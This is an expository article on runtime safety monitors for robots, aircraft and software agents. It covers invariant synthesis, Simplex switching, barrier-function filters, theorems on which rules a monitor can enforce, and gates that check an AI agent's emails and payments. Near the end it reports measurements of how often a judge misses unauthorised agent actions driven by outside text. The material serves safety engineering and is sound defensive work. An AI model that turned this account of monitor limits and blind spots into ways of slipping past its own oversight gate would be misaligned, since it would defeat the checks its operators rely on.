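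The gripper was the only case with no safe strategy. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it could not stop a tilted gripper from closing on a box. KUKA agreed that falling parts were not very dangerous in the storage area, where they would drop from a low height, so the team could limit the invariant to other areas. A gripper lock made this compromise unnecessary.

LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* (2024) lists a fifth invariant for the runway robot, that it must not fall. The laboratory also lists a Kuhn livestock-feeding robot as an SMOF application, but its summary doesn't give the number of invariants or the results. For KUKA and Sterela, the evidence is that suitable rules exist and satisfy the requirements in a model. Masson gives no accident or false-alarm rates from robots in service.

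### Diagnosis, tuned permissiveness and suggested interventions

When SMOF found no solution, its output didn't show why. The engineer could remove the permissiveness requirement and search again to see whether safety was achievable without it, but then had to work out by hand which states the robot could no longer reach. Masson developed three remedies.

The diagnosis tool takes a strategy that is safe but not permissive and checks separately whether the robot can still reach each state. It lists the states that the robot can no longer reach and the combinations of warning state and intervention that cut them off. For the KUKA robot with brakes only, the unreachable state is the one with high speed and a folded arm. Masson also added a simplifier that makes rules easier to review. It reduced one braking rule from a list of 82 warning states to seven conditions.

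Tuned permissiveness drops the requirement that every harmless state stay reachable. Instead, the engineer names the functions the robot needs and the states they require, such as a speed above zero for movement. If the KUKA robot never has to exceed the maximum speed, the brakes are enough without an arm lock. LAAS-CNRS considers this option very useful in practice, because the general requirement is often why no solution can be found. But the engineer has to list every important function, because the monitor may block any that are left out.

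The third remedy is to suggest new interventions. The algorithm starts with "magical" interventions that can remove any steps that cause problems, then uses the resulting strategy to work out what a real intervention would have to do. The engineer then rejects candidates that nobody could build and adds preconditions to the rest. Masson implemented the diagnosis and the tuning, but only described the algorithm for suggesting interventions.

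None of the three relaxes a safety invariant. Masson leaves that decision to experts, since it affects the safety of the whole system.

### LabGuard and the translation of laboratory rules

Many safety rules already exist in writing, for instance in laboratory manuals. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a language model to translate such rules into a form that a monitor for laboratory robots can check. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, becomes six entries:

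- The type of constraint is chemical incompatibility.
- The substances are the acid and the hypochlorite.
- The actions to check are pouring, transferring and mixing.
- The condition is that the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance.
- The severity is high.
- The intervention is to block the action.

A compiler then selects a ready-made check for that type of constraint and fills in the details. The language model is not used while the robot is working. If the robot is about to pour the acid into a beaker of hypochlorite, the monitor blocks the action.

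To train and test the translator, the researchers collected 203 rules from manuals, chemical hazard statements, a chemical safety reference and their own experts. They added paraphrases to bring the total to 812, and five people reviewed every item. The main test used rules from a source that was missing from the training data. The translator scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule applies to, on a measure that penalises both omissions and wrong additions. But it reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as "80 < temp" instead of "temp > 80".

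Yang and colleagues also replayed 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe:

| Source of the monitor's rules | Unsafe scenarios caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 7 | 63 |
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 36 |
| LabGuard's translator | 41 | 29 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 16 |

Translation errors account for a net 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. The other 16 would have occurred even with perfect translations, because LabGuard has no type of check for them. For example, to catch a reaction that produces heat, the monitor would need to track it over time.

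How well the translator reproduced the conditions had little effect on how many unsafe scenarios the monitor caught. When the training data included rules from all the sources, agreement was 87.5% by a lenient measure, and the monitor caught 58.6% of the unsafe scenarios. With one source left out, agreement fell to 20.4%, but the catch rate fell only to 58.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that catching unsafe scenarios depends mostly on activating the right check for the right action. The scenarios may also be too coarse to expose a wrong number. For example, a monitor that enforces a limit of 90 degrees instead of 80 passes any test that heats the liquid to 120.

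In the paper's main result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% of simulated runs with monitors built using an untrained translator to 23.8% with monitors built using the trained one. Because both figures come from runs with a monitor, the drop measures the value of better translation, not the value of having a monitor. The safety layer itself recorded the unsafe events, so hazards it could not recognise were not counted. The simulated robots completed their tasks at least as often as before, and the monitor changed fewer than 0.5% of their control steps. No test involved a physical robot or real chemicals.

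### A deterministic safety agent for robots near people

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, apply a language model to ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The model helps engineers during design to turn the standard's text into formulas. At run time, an image-recognition program detects people and fixed code compares their distance with this condition:

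*d* ≥ *v*max × *T* + 1.5 × *d*brake

Here *v*max is the highest speed at which the robot and a person can approach each other, *T* is the delay from camera to decision, and *d*brake is the robot's longest braking distance. The robot stops when a person comes closer than the minimum distance and slows down in a zone just beyond that distance.

The researchers measured the delay over 10,000 cycles in three scenes: one clearly visible worker, one partly hidden worker, and several workers. The delay averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds. The longest delays observed were between 53 and 58 milliseconds, but this is not a proven upper limit.

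With a delay of 58 milliseconds and the 2-metre braking distance from the example above, the warehouse robot would need a margin of 3.1 metres for a person standing still. The factor of 1.5 allows for a braking distance up to 50% longer, but the slippery floor in the table doubles it. The formula also includes a person's walking speed only during the delay, not while the robot brakes. This makes little difference for a machine that stops within a few centimetres, but a person walking towards the warehouse robot covers nearly 3 metres during its two seconds of braking.

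The system runs on two computers that check each other. In fault tests, it detected a frozen image processor after 2 milliseconds and a drop in the power supply after 38 milliseconds. A sensor fault took 2 seconds to detect because the designers had set the detection threshold to avoid false alarms. The second computer can keep protecting people during those 2 seconds if it does not depend on the same sensor.

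Huang and colleagues tested the timing and the fault detection but report no test of the translation. Nobody can tell from their results how often the model would omit or misread a requirement, so engineers have to compare every formula with the standard. They also have to measure the braking distance on the actual robot, because no standard contains it.

### When the hazard analysis omits a hazard

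If the analysts overlook a hazard, SMOF's model contains no catastrophic state for it. The search can still find a strategy and NuSMV can still confirm that it is safe, because "safe" means only that the robot avoids the catastrophic states in the model. For example, if nobody considered that a tall load might tip over when the warehouse robot brakes hard, the stopping rule would pass every check, and the monitor could tip the load by stopping the robot.

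A different analysis method may find hazards that the first one missed. Negri used STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which examines each command in a control system to identify when it would be dangerous. A stop command, for instance, can be missing, come too late or last too long. This directs attention to accidents in which every part works as designed. In one of Negri's scenarios, staff wear yellow vests that did not appear in the perception system's training data, so the robot never receives the command to stop. Negri's slides describe a framework still in development and do not compare STPA with HAZOP on the same robot.

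Software can also look for invariants in records of a system's behaviour. Masson cites work on drones in which a tool inferred that a drone can land only if the platform is horizontal, a condition an engineer might not have thought to write down. But this method requires extensive testing beforehand, and the tool can learn only from situations that occurred in the tests. If no load tipped over during testing, for example, the tool has no basis for inferring a limit on how hard the robot brakes.

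## How the monitor intervenes

Most of the rules in SMOF's case studies apply a brake or a lock. A monitor can also refuse a single command, hand control to a simpler controller, or lower a requested speed just enough to keep the robot safe. The more elaborate interventions disrupt the work less but require a more accurate model of how the robot moves.

### Blocking a command and stopping the machine

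When a monitor blocks a command, it does not pass the command on, and everything else continues as before. For example, when ELEKTRA's safety bag refuses a signal, the signal stays at stop. Blocking suits separate actions with a clear beginning, especially irreversible ones such as deleting files.

Blocking a command protects people only if the machine is safe without that command. Suppose a robot keeps its speed and direction until it receives another instruction. If the monitor blocks a command to turn left because a person is standing there, the robot drives into the shelf ahead.

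Conditions can also change after the monitor has allowed an action. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, using simulations of agents that control robots. The methods that checked actions beforehand blocked unauthorised ones about equally well. Qin and colleagues' system also watched actions in progress, and could interrupt them, roll them back or let a person take over. When conditions drifted during an action, 100% of unsafe actions continued without this monitoring, compared with 22.2% with it. Since some still continued, the monitor also has to be good at noticing the change.

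Stopping acts on the whole machine instead of one command. It suits ground robots because they stay still once stopped, so the monitor does not have to plan what comes next. But the robot needs enough distance to stop, and a monitor that stops it too readily prevents useful work. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024), a review of methods for keeping robots safe, describes early self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

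### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified core system with a simpler backup controller. A monitor watches the machine, and a switch selects which of the two controls it. Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, the aerospace term for checking a controller's commands during operation and changing the unsafe ones. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, its main attraction is that developers can change the core system without repeating the safety proof, which depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. The core system can be a neural network or a human pilot.

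For the warehouse robot, the backup could be a short routine that slows the robot by 1 metre per second every second. The monitor has to switch to it early enough to prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Designers therefore work with the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on.

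With this backup, the robot is in the recoverable set if it is at least its braking distance from the obstacle. That distance is *v*²/2 at speed *v*, or 2 metres at full speed. The set depends on the backup as well as the robot. Stronger brakes or a backup that can also steer would enlarge it.

In the switching test, the monitor calculates the state that a command would lead to and checks whether that state is still recoverable before passing the command on. Suppose the robot is 2.15 metres from a shelf and the monitor checks ten times per second. The core system sends a command to continue at 2 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the robot would be 1.95 metres from the shelf, which is less than the 2 metres it needs to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes immediately. If the brakes respond at once, the robot stops 15 cm from the shelf.

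Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, which makes the test a quick lookup, but the calculation is hard for complicated machines. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method for finding the largest possible set takes exponentially more computation as variables are added, and in practice it handles no more than six. A robot with a wheeled base and an arm easily exceeds that.

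Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup before accepting each command. It checks that the simulated robot reaches a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill, without hitting anything. The simulation can include a new obstacle immediately, whereas a stored set may need recalculation. But the simulation's errors grow with the length of the recovery, so it suits a robot that stops in two seconds better than a ship that needs several minutes.

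Another advantage of simulation is that the backup does not have to be reliable. Whenever the monitor accepts a command, it already has a complete recovery path that passed the check. If the backup fails to find a new path in the next cycle, the machine can follow the old one. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that even a neural network can propose the recoveries, as long as the monitor checks each one.

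After switching, the monitor has to decide when to give control back. An unlatched design does so as soon as the switching test passes again. A latched design waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. Some backups keep control and finish the task themselves, more slowly. Such a backup must be able to do the task, while a pure recovery controller only has to get the machine out of danger.

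### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch replaces even a slightly unsafe command from the core system with full braking. A more precise filter would replace it with the closest safe command. Control barrier functions are a common way to do this.

A barrier function *h*(*x*) assigns a number to each state *x* of the machine. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast it may fall:

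d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The robot may use up its margin quickly when it is far from the boundary, only slowly when it is near the boundary, and not at all when it is on the boundary.

The filter then solves an optimisation problem in every cycle. Among the commands *u* that the motors can carry out, it picks the one that makes

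‖*u* − *u*task‖²

as small as possible, subject to

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

In these formulas, *u*task is the core system's request, *f* describes how the state changes without a command, and *g* describes the effect of the command. Multiplying by ∇*h*, the gradient of *h*, gives the rate at which *h* changes, so the second formula restates the limit above. A computer can solve this kind of problem, a quadratic program, while the robot is moving.

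Suppose the warehouse robot is 1.5 metres from an obstacle and must keep 0.5 metres away. Let *h* be the remaining distance, 1.0 metre, and let α(*h*) = *h*, so that the robot's approach speed in metres per second cannot exceed the remaining distance in metres. If the robot approaches at speed *u*, *h* falls at the rate *u*, and the condition becomes −*u* + 1.0 ≥ 0. If the core system requests 1.8 metres per second, the filter sends the closest permitted speed, 1.0. It would pass on a request for 0.7 unchanged.

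If the core system keeps requesting 1.8, the robot slows down smoothly:

| Time | Distance to the obstacle | Speed the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.50 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.87 m | 0.37 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.64 m | 0.14 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.55 m | 0.05 m/s |

In this model the robot gets ever closer to the 0.5-metre limit but never crosses it. The designer can tune the approach by multiplying the remaining distance by a factor *k*, so that α(*h*) = *kh*. The next table shows the effect on a robot that arrives at 1.8 metres per second:

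| *k* | Distance at which the filter starts to act | Speed allowed at 1.5 m | Braking needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.9 m/s² |
| 1 | 2.3 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 1.8 m/s (no change) | 3.6 m/s² |

The warehouse robot can brake at only 1 m/s², so from this speed it could follow the filter's commands only with *k* at 0.5. With *k* at 1, the filter would be safe in theory, but the real robot would slow down later than commanded. If it were still moving at 1.8 m/s when it was 1.5 metres from the obstacle, it would need 1.62 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle.

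A barrier function that includes the speed avoids this problem. For a vehicle that can brake at 1 m/s², Hobbs and colleagues use *h* = 2*s* − *v*², where *s* is the remaining distance and *v* the speed. It is positive exactly when the vehicle has more than enough room to stop. The command is now an acceleration *u*, and the condition becomes 2*v*(1 + *u*) ≤ α(*h*). With 1 metre remaining, a speed of 1 metre per second and α(*h*) = *h*, this gives *u* ≤ −0.5. If the core system commands a steady speed, the filter brakes at half the available strength. A Simplex switch would not intervene yet, because the vehicle needs only half a metre to stop, and would brake fully later.

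Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part. Hsu and colleagues report that existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of machines and become impractical for complex ones. The filter also needs a backup for when no available command satisfies the condition, for instance after a push moves the robot outside the safe set.

A barrier-function filter suits the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own programs on small wheeled robots over the internet. Its staff could not verify every program users submit, so the filter keeps the robots from colliding. Simple models describe the robots well enough for staff to work out the safe sets in advance, and the filter's small changes to the robots' commands leave each experiment close to what its user intended.

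### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Developers can subtract reward for collisions, but this only discourages collisions, and the program still has to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

A shield is a monitor that sits between the policy and the machine and replaces unsafe actions during training, afterwards or both. In the case above, if a learning robot tries to move at 1.8 metres per second, a barrier-function shield sends 1.0 instead. A switching shield would brake once the next state was no longer recoverable. Model predictive shielding uses the simulation test to check whether the backup could still reach a safe state after the policy's next action.

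Shielding can prevent the learner from discovering which actions are dangerous. If the reward doesn't reflect the shield's corrections, the policy may keep outputting 1.8 because doing so never has bad consequences. The policy would then be unsafe on a robot without the shield. One remedy is to include the distance from the safety boundary in the reward. Hsu and colleagues cite work in which this made interventions less frequent and helped learning.

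The shield can be a learned program that estimates the risk of each action. Hsu and colleagues caution that these estimates have no guarantee, however well they work in practice. They see more promise in using a neural network as the backup and checking its recoveries by simulation.

### What all safety filters share

Hsu and colleagues prove that these methods are versions of one design. Each has a backup, a check and a way of intervening. Let Δ(*x*, *u*) be the result of checking action *u* in state *x*, where zero or more means a pass. Their safety-filter theorem sets two requirements:

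- If an action passes, the machine is not in a failure state now, and after the action the backup can keep it safe forever, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed limits.
- If the backup's own action passes, then so does the action that the filter finally sends.

If the backup's action passes at the start, the machine never enters a failure state, whatever the core system requests.

The proof applies the same reasoning to each action in turn. If the filter sends an action that passes the check, the backup will still work from the next state. A very cautious check might later reject even the backup's action, but the filter should use the backup anyway, because the previous check already established that it is safe.

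The backup may never take control. What matters is that every permitted action leaves it usable. Hsu and colleagues derive the guarantees of several filters from the theorem:

| Filter | What it checks | Backup | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible safe set | The worst possible next state is still in the set | The best available way to avoid failure | Use the backup |
| Control barrier function | The margin shrinks slowly enough | The action that increases the margin fastest | Use the closest action that passes |
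| Model predictive shielding | The simulated backup reaches a known safe state | Any controller with such a state to aim for | Use the backup |
| Robot in an unmapped building | The robot can stop within space it has already seen to be free | Braking | Brake |

Blocking also fits this pattern. Its backup is to do nothing new, so blocking works for a railway signal but fails for a robot that is already moving.

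The "forever" guarantee of the last filter in the table assumes that the building is static and that the robot knows its exact position. The filter would make the robot slow down before a blind corner, but the guarantee does not cover a person who walks into space that was free a moment ago.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. Around the third call, the F-16 automatically rolled upright and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

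The US Air Force had begun to install the system responsible, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in 2014. It is a Simplex design with a pilot as the core system, and it decides by simulating its backup:

1. It takes the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation system and the shape of the ground from a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.
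3. It compares this path with the terrain plus a safety buffer.
4. If the two meet, it takes control and flies the recovery.
5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This official count is undated and probably old, because other totals are higher. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

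These results are unusually strong for a runtime monitor, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without intervention. But calculating a miss rate requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of rescues. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, but there have been too few rescues to establish such a precise figure on their own.

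The designers worried at least as much about nuisance activations. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the pilots' ratings, researchers concluded that an activation is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the recovery would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have reacted by then.

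The aircraft over Arizona lost more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to more than 1,300 feet of altitude. Pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which reduces nuisance activations but gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues explain the criterion but do not report how often nuisance activations occur in service.

### ASTM F3269 and conflicts between backups

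ASTM F3269, which builds on Simplex, was ASTM International's first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say the approach requires heavy verification of the monitor, the switching logic and the backup, so that an aircraft can use a complex controller that current methods cannot certify. A second version of the standard also allows filters that change commands gradually. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the core system.

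The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, for example one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Two of them may need to act at once. A modular design keeps the backups separate and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. Engineers can verify each backup on its own, but the aircraft may pull up from the ground into forbidden airspace. An integrated design looks for one manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

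### Interventions that cause harm

A monitor that can take control can also cause an accident. If the F-16's navigation system fails and reports the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A correct recovery is dangerous too if the aircraft is connected to a tanker for refuelling.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system must not act during refuelling or landing, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a component it relies on has failed, and the pilot can always interrupt it. Each of these exceptions leaves the pilot unprotected for a while. The designers accepted this because a system that caused crashes would be worse than one that sometimes stayed inactive.

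For the warehouse robot, the corresponding remedy is to check the effects of braking too. If hard braking could tip a tall load, a fallen load is another failure state the backup has to avoid. Braking half as hard might keep the load upright, but it doubles the braking distance at full speed from 2 to 4 metres, so the monitor has to act earlier. If the robot is pressing someone against a shelf, the backup has to release the pressure instead of holding still.

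### Machines and treatments that cannot simply stop

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so its backup needs a motion that the aircraft can safely repeat. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a loiter circle, a circular path clear of terrain and other traffic. The monitor accepts a command only if the aircraft could still reach such a circle afterwards. For a spacecraft approaching another, the safe motion can be an orbit around the target that needs no thrust and never comes too close.

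A loiter circle is safe only while the fuel lasts. It gives a pilot or a planning program time to find somewhere to land, so the monitor's check should reserve enough fuel for both the circling and the landing.

Stopping a treatment partway raises a similar problem, so the medical agents of Huang, Jennings and Fox treated abandoned tasks differently from cancelled ones. The switching test suggests that a monitor could also check, before each dose, that the patient would still have a safe way to end the treatment, such as a schedule of decreasing doses and enough of the drug to complete it. If there were none, the monitor would object before the dose instead of interrupting the course later. A patient's response is harder to predict than a braking distance, so a doctor would have to review the plan during the treatment.

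### Acting too late

The switching test depends on an accurate estimate of the machine's state and an accurate prediction of its motion. A late sensor reading or a worn brake can make the monitor intervene too late to keep the machine safe. A simulation that checks the robot's position every tenth of a second can also miss a narrow post, because at full speed the robot moves 20 cm between checks.

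Designers can use shorter steps or add a buffer around obstacles. They can also replace the single predicted path with a forward-reachable set, which contains every state the machine could reach, even under the worst combination of disturbances. The monitor then accepts a command only if none of these states is a failure.

An overly cautious monitor causes the same problem as the cars on the off-ramp. If it assumes that any pedestrian might step in front of the robot at any moment, the robot has no acceptable path through a crowded aisle and freezes. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that adjust their assumptions to how people are behaving. These filters let the robot move again, but they usually can't guarantee safety for all future time, because a person who has walked predictably for a minute can still turn around.

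A monitor that has missed the last chance to recover should still act. Braking fully before an unavoidable collision reduces the impact, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a method for choosing the control that does the least damage.

### Repeated switching

An unlatched monitor can take and release control many times per second. Suppose the core system keeps driving the robot toward a shelf. The monitor brakes, the robot returns to the recoverable set, the monitor releases control, and the core system accelerates again. Engineers call this chatter. It wears out brakes and motors, interrupts other components and is unpleasant for passengers.

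The simplest fix is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking control and giving it back. The warehouse robot's monitor might brake when less than 10 cm of spare distance remains and return control only when there is at least 50 cm. The robot then moves less jerkily but loses some time at each obstacle. A latch goes further by holding the intervention until it is released, which may require a person. Auto GCAS uses a temporary latch, which holds the recovery until the aircraft is on a safe course.

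Barrier functions reduce chatter by changing commands gradually instead of switching them abruptly. But a robot with such a filter can still creep towards a shelf for as long as its core system directs it there. To resolve this, the core system needs to account for the filter when it plans. In one test that Hsu and colleagues describe, a small remote-controlled car nudged towards a self-driving car, whose planner factored in how its safety filter would react and steered gently away.

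## Which rules a monitor can enforce

However a monitor intervenes, it cannot enforce every rule. Whether it can enforce a particular one depends largely on when a violation becomes visible.

### Safety properties and promises

"Never exceed 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person" is a safety property. If the warehouse robot breaks this rule, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. In general, a rule is a safety property if every sequence of actions that violates it has a finite beginning that guarantees a violation, whatever follows. Computer scientists call such a beginning a bad prefix. In symbols, let *P* be the set of sequences that obey the rule. *P* is a safety property if, for every sequence *x* outside *P*, there is some number *n* such that no sequence starting with *x*₁ … *x*ₙ belongs to *P*.

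The rule "every box eventually reaches its shelf" has no bad prefixes, because a box that has not arrived after a year may still arrive the next day. This is a liveness property, meaning that any finite sequence can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

Whether a rule is a safety or a liveness property does not depend on how much harm breaking it would cause. "Never print in green" is a safety property, even though printing in green is harmless. A patient's life may depend on the rule "a patient with an infection eventually gets antibiotics", but it is a liveness property. Adding a one-hour deadline makes it a safety property, because the rule is then broken as soon as the hour passes without antibiotics.

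### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs by some finite step and no later step can undo it. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. To prevent a violation, it has to halt the program after a finite number of steps. It may do so only when no continuation could satisfy the rule, because otherwise it might halt a program that would have complied.

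One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program at any attempt to send a message. The logic is trivial, but engineers still have to find every way the program can send a message.

As another example, suppose a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the program can stop running.

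Some rules depend on how different possible runs of a program compare, so a monitor observing one run cannot check them. For example, whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as forbidding all output after the program has read the secret.

A halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program, so the rule is still broken. A halting monitor cannot enforce the one-hour limit for antibiotics for the same reason.

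Halting makes rules easy to combine. Two halting monitors watching the same program enforce both their rules, because a halted program breaks neither. Monitors that do more than halt can conflict, since one may brake while another speeds up.

### Edit automata, which hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress an action and insert it later. They model such monitors as edit automata.

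An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the program tries to pay, the automaton holds the payment back and lets the program continue as if it had gone through. If a confirmation comes, the automaton releases both; otherwise, the payment never happens. Either way, the actions that take effect obey the rule. A halting monitor would have to allow the payment or stop the program at once, without knowing whether a confirmation would follow.

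This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite sequence obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings obey it. The automaton releases the actions it is holding each time the sequence so far is valid, so it never holds an action in a valid sequence forever. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about transactions. The monitor must also be able to compute whether a finite sequence is valid, and doing nothing must count as valid.

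The automaton still cannot enforce some rules that require an action to happen eventually. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. It closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the automaton would hold the program's actions back forever. Payments would cause the same problem if each needed its own confirmation and the next payment always began before the previous one was confirmed.

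A monitor can also hold an action back only if the program can continue without the action's real effects. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email. Similarly, a robot's monitor cannot postpone a turn until it knows what the robot will do afterwards.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible actions

Many actions of software agents, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) therefore analyses a gate that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect and cannot undo it afterwards.

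Let *p* be the sequence of actions the agent proposes and *c* the sequence that takes effect. A good gate has two properties:

- **Soundness** means that the result obeys the policy whatever the agent proposes. For every *p*, *c* ∈ *P*.
- **Transparency** means that the gate leaves an obedient agent alone. If *p* ∈ *P*, then *c*ₙ = *p*ₙ for every *n*.

If the gate ends up blocking everything, *c* is finite, and soundness requires only that it contain no bad prefix.

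According to the theorem, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when *P* is a safety property that permits at least one sequence and the gate can compute whether a finite sequence contains a bad prefix. Ray proves a more detailed version for gates whose memory consists only of stored values and counters.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that records the actions that have taken effect and blocks any proposal that would complete a bad prefix. No bad prefix ever takes effect, so the gate is sound. An obedient agent never proposes an action that would complete a bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with such an agent.

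For the other direction, suppose that *P* is not a safety property. Then some sequence *x* violates the policy even though each of its finite beginnings could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Under the payment rule, *x* could be one payment that is never confirmed, followed by endless reading of emails. Suppose the agent proposes *x* one action at a time. At every step, the actions proposed so far could have come from an agent that will satisfy the policy, so transparency requires the gate to allow the latest one. The gate therefore allows all of *x*, and soundness fails. The gate must also be able to recognise bad prefixes, because a sound and transparent gate passes a finite sequence unchanged exactly when the sequence has no bad prefix.

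Ray's own definition of soundness requires only that *c* have no bad prefixes, even when *c* is infinite. This makes no difference for safety properties, but the second half of the proof needs the stronger condition that all of *c* obey the policy. Under Ray's definition, a gate that approved everything would be sound for the payment rule, because that rule has no bad prefixes.

Making random decisions or substituting actions does not let the gate enforce more policies, though a good substitute can disrupt the work less than a block. Designers can enforce more policies by giving up transparency. For instance, a gate that blocks all payments satisfies the payment rule, but it also blocks every legitimate payment. It is usually better to change the rule, for example to "Pay only after a confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can check by looking at the past.

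### An assistant with three rules

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. It has three rules:

1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in one day.
3. Send nothing after the user has revoked permission.

The gate can check the second rule exactly by keeping one running total per recipient and day. Suppose the cap is €500 and a recipient has already received €420 today. The gate blocks a transfer of €100, because the total would be €520, but allows one of €80. The gate also needs a clock that the agent cannot change. For the third rule, it only has to record whether the user has revoked permission.

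*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for rules of exactly this kind, such as one that lets a shop's agent exchange an order only if the customer has confirmed that particular exchange. The paper proves that the gate allows an action only when the written policy does. This guarantee applies if the gate's data are accurate and every action with consequences passes through it.

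Checking a set of rules can be harder than enforcing it. A mistake could leave the rules unable to block anything, so a developer may want to check whether they ever can. Ray proves that no program can do this for all policies if they may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such policies can imitate any computer program, so the check amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. The check becomes possible if counters only increase and policies compare them only with fixed limits, as spending caps do.

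The first rule is different because a counter can't determine whether an email contains personal data. "The tall man in flat 3 has started dialysis" identifies someone without giving a name or number. The gate must rely on a judge, usually a language model, that reads the email and estimates the risk. The theorem still applies if the judge is always right, but real judges make mistakes.

### Misses against false alarms

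A judge typically gives each action a score, and the gate blocks those at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. For a given set of information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, which follows from a result Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Reducing both kinds of error requires better information, such as who asked for the action.

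Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured how severe the trade-off can be. They tested a score for how strongly outside text, such as a web page or a tool's output, had influenced an agent's action. High influence can be a sign of attack, but legitimate actions can also depend on outside text, as when an agent looks up Alice's account number to pay her. With one scoring model, a threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones. A stricter threshold caught 36 unauthorised actions but also flagged 30 of 48 authorised ones.

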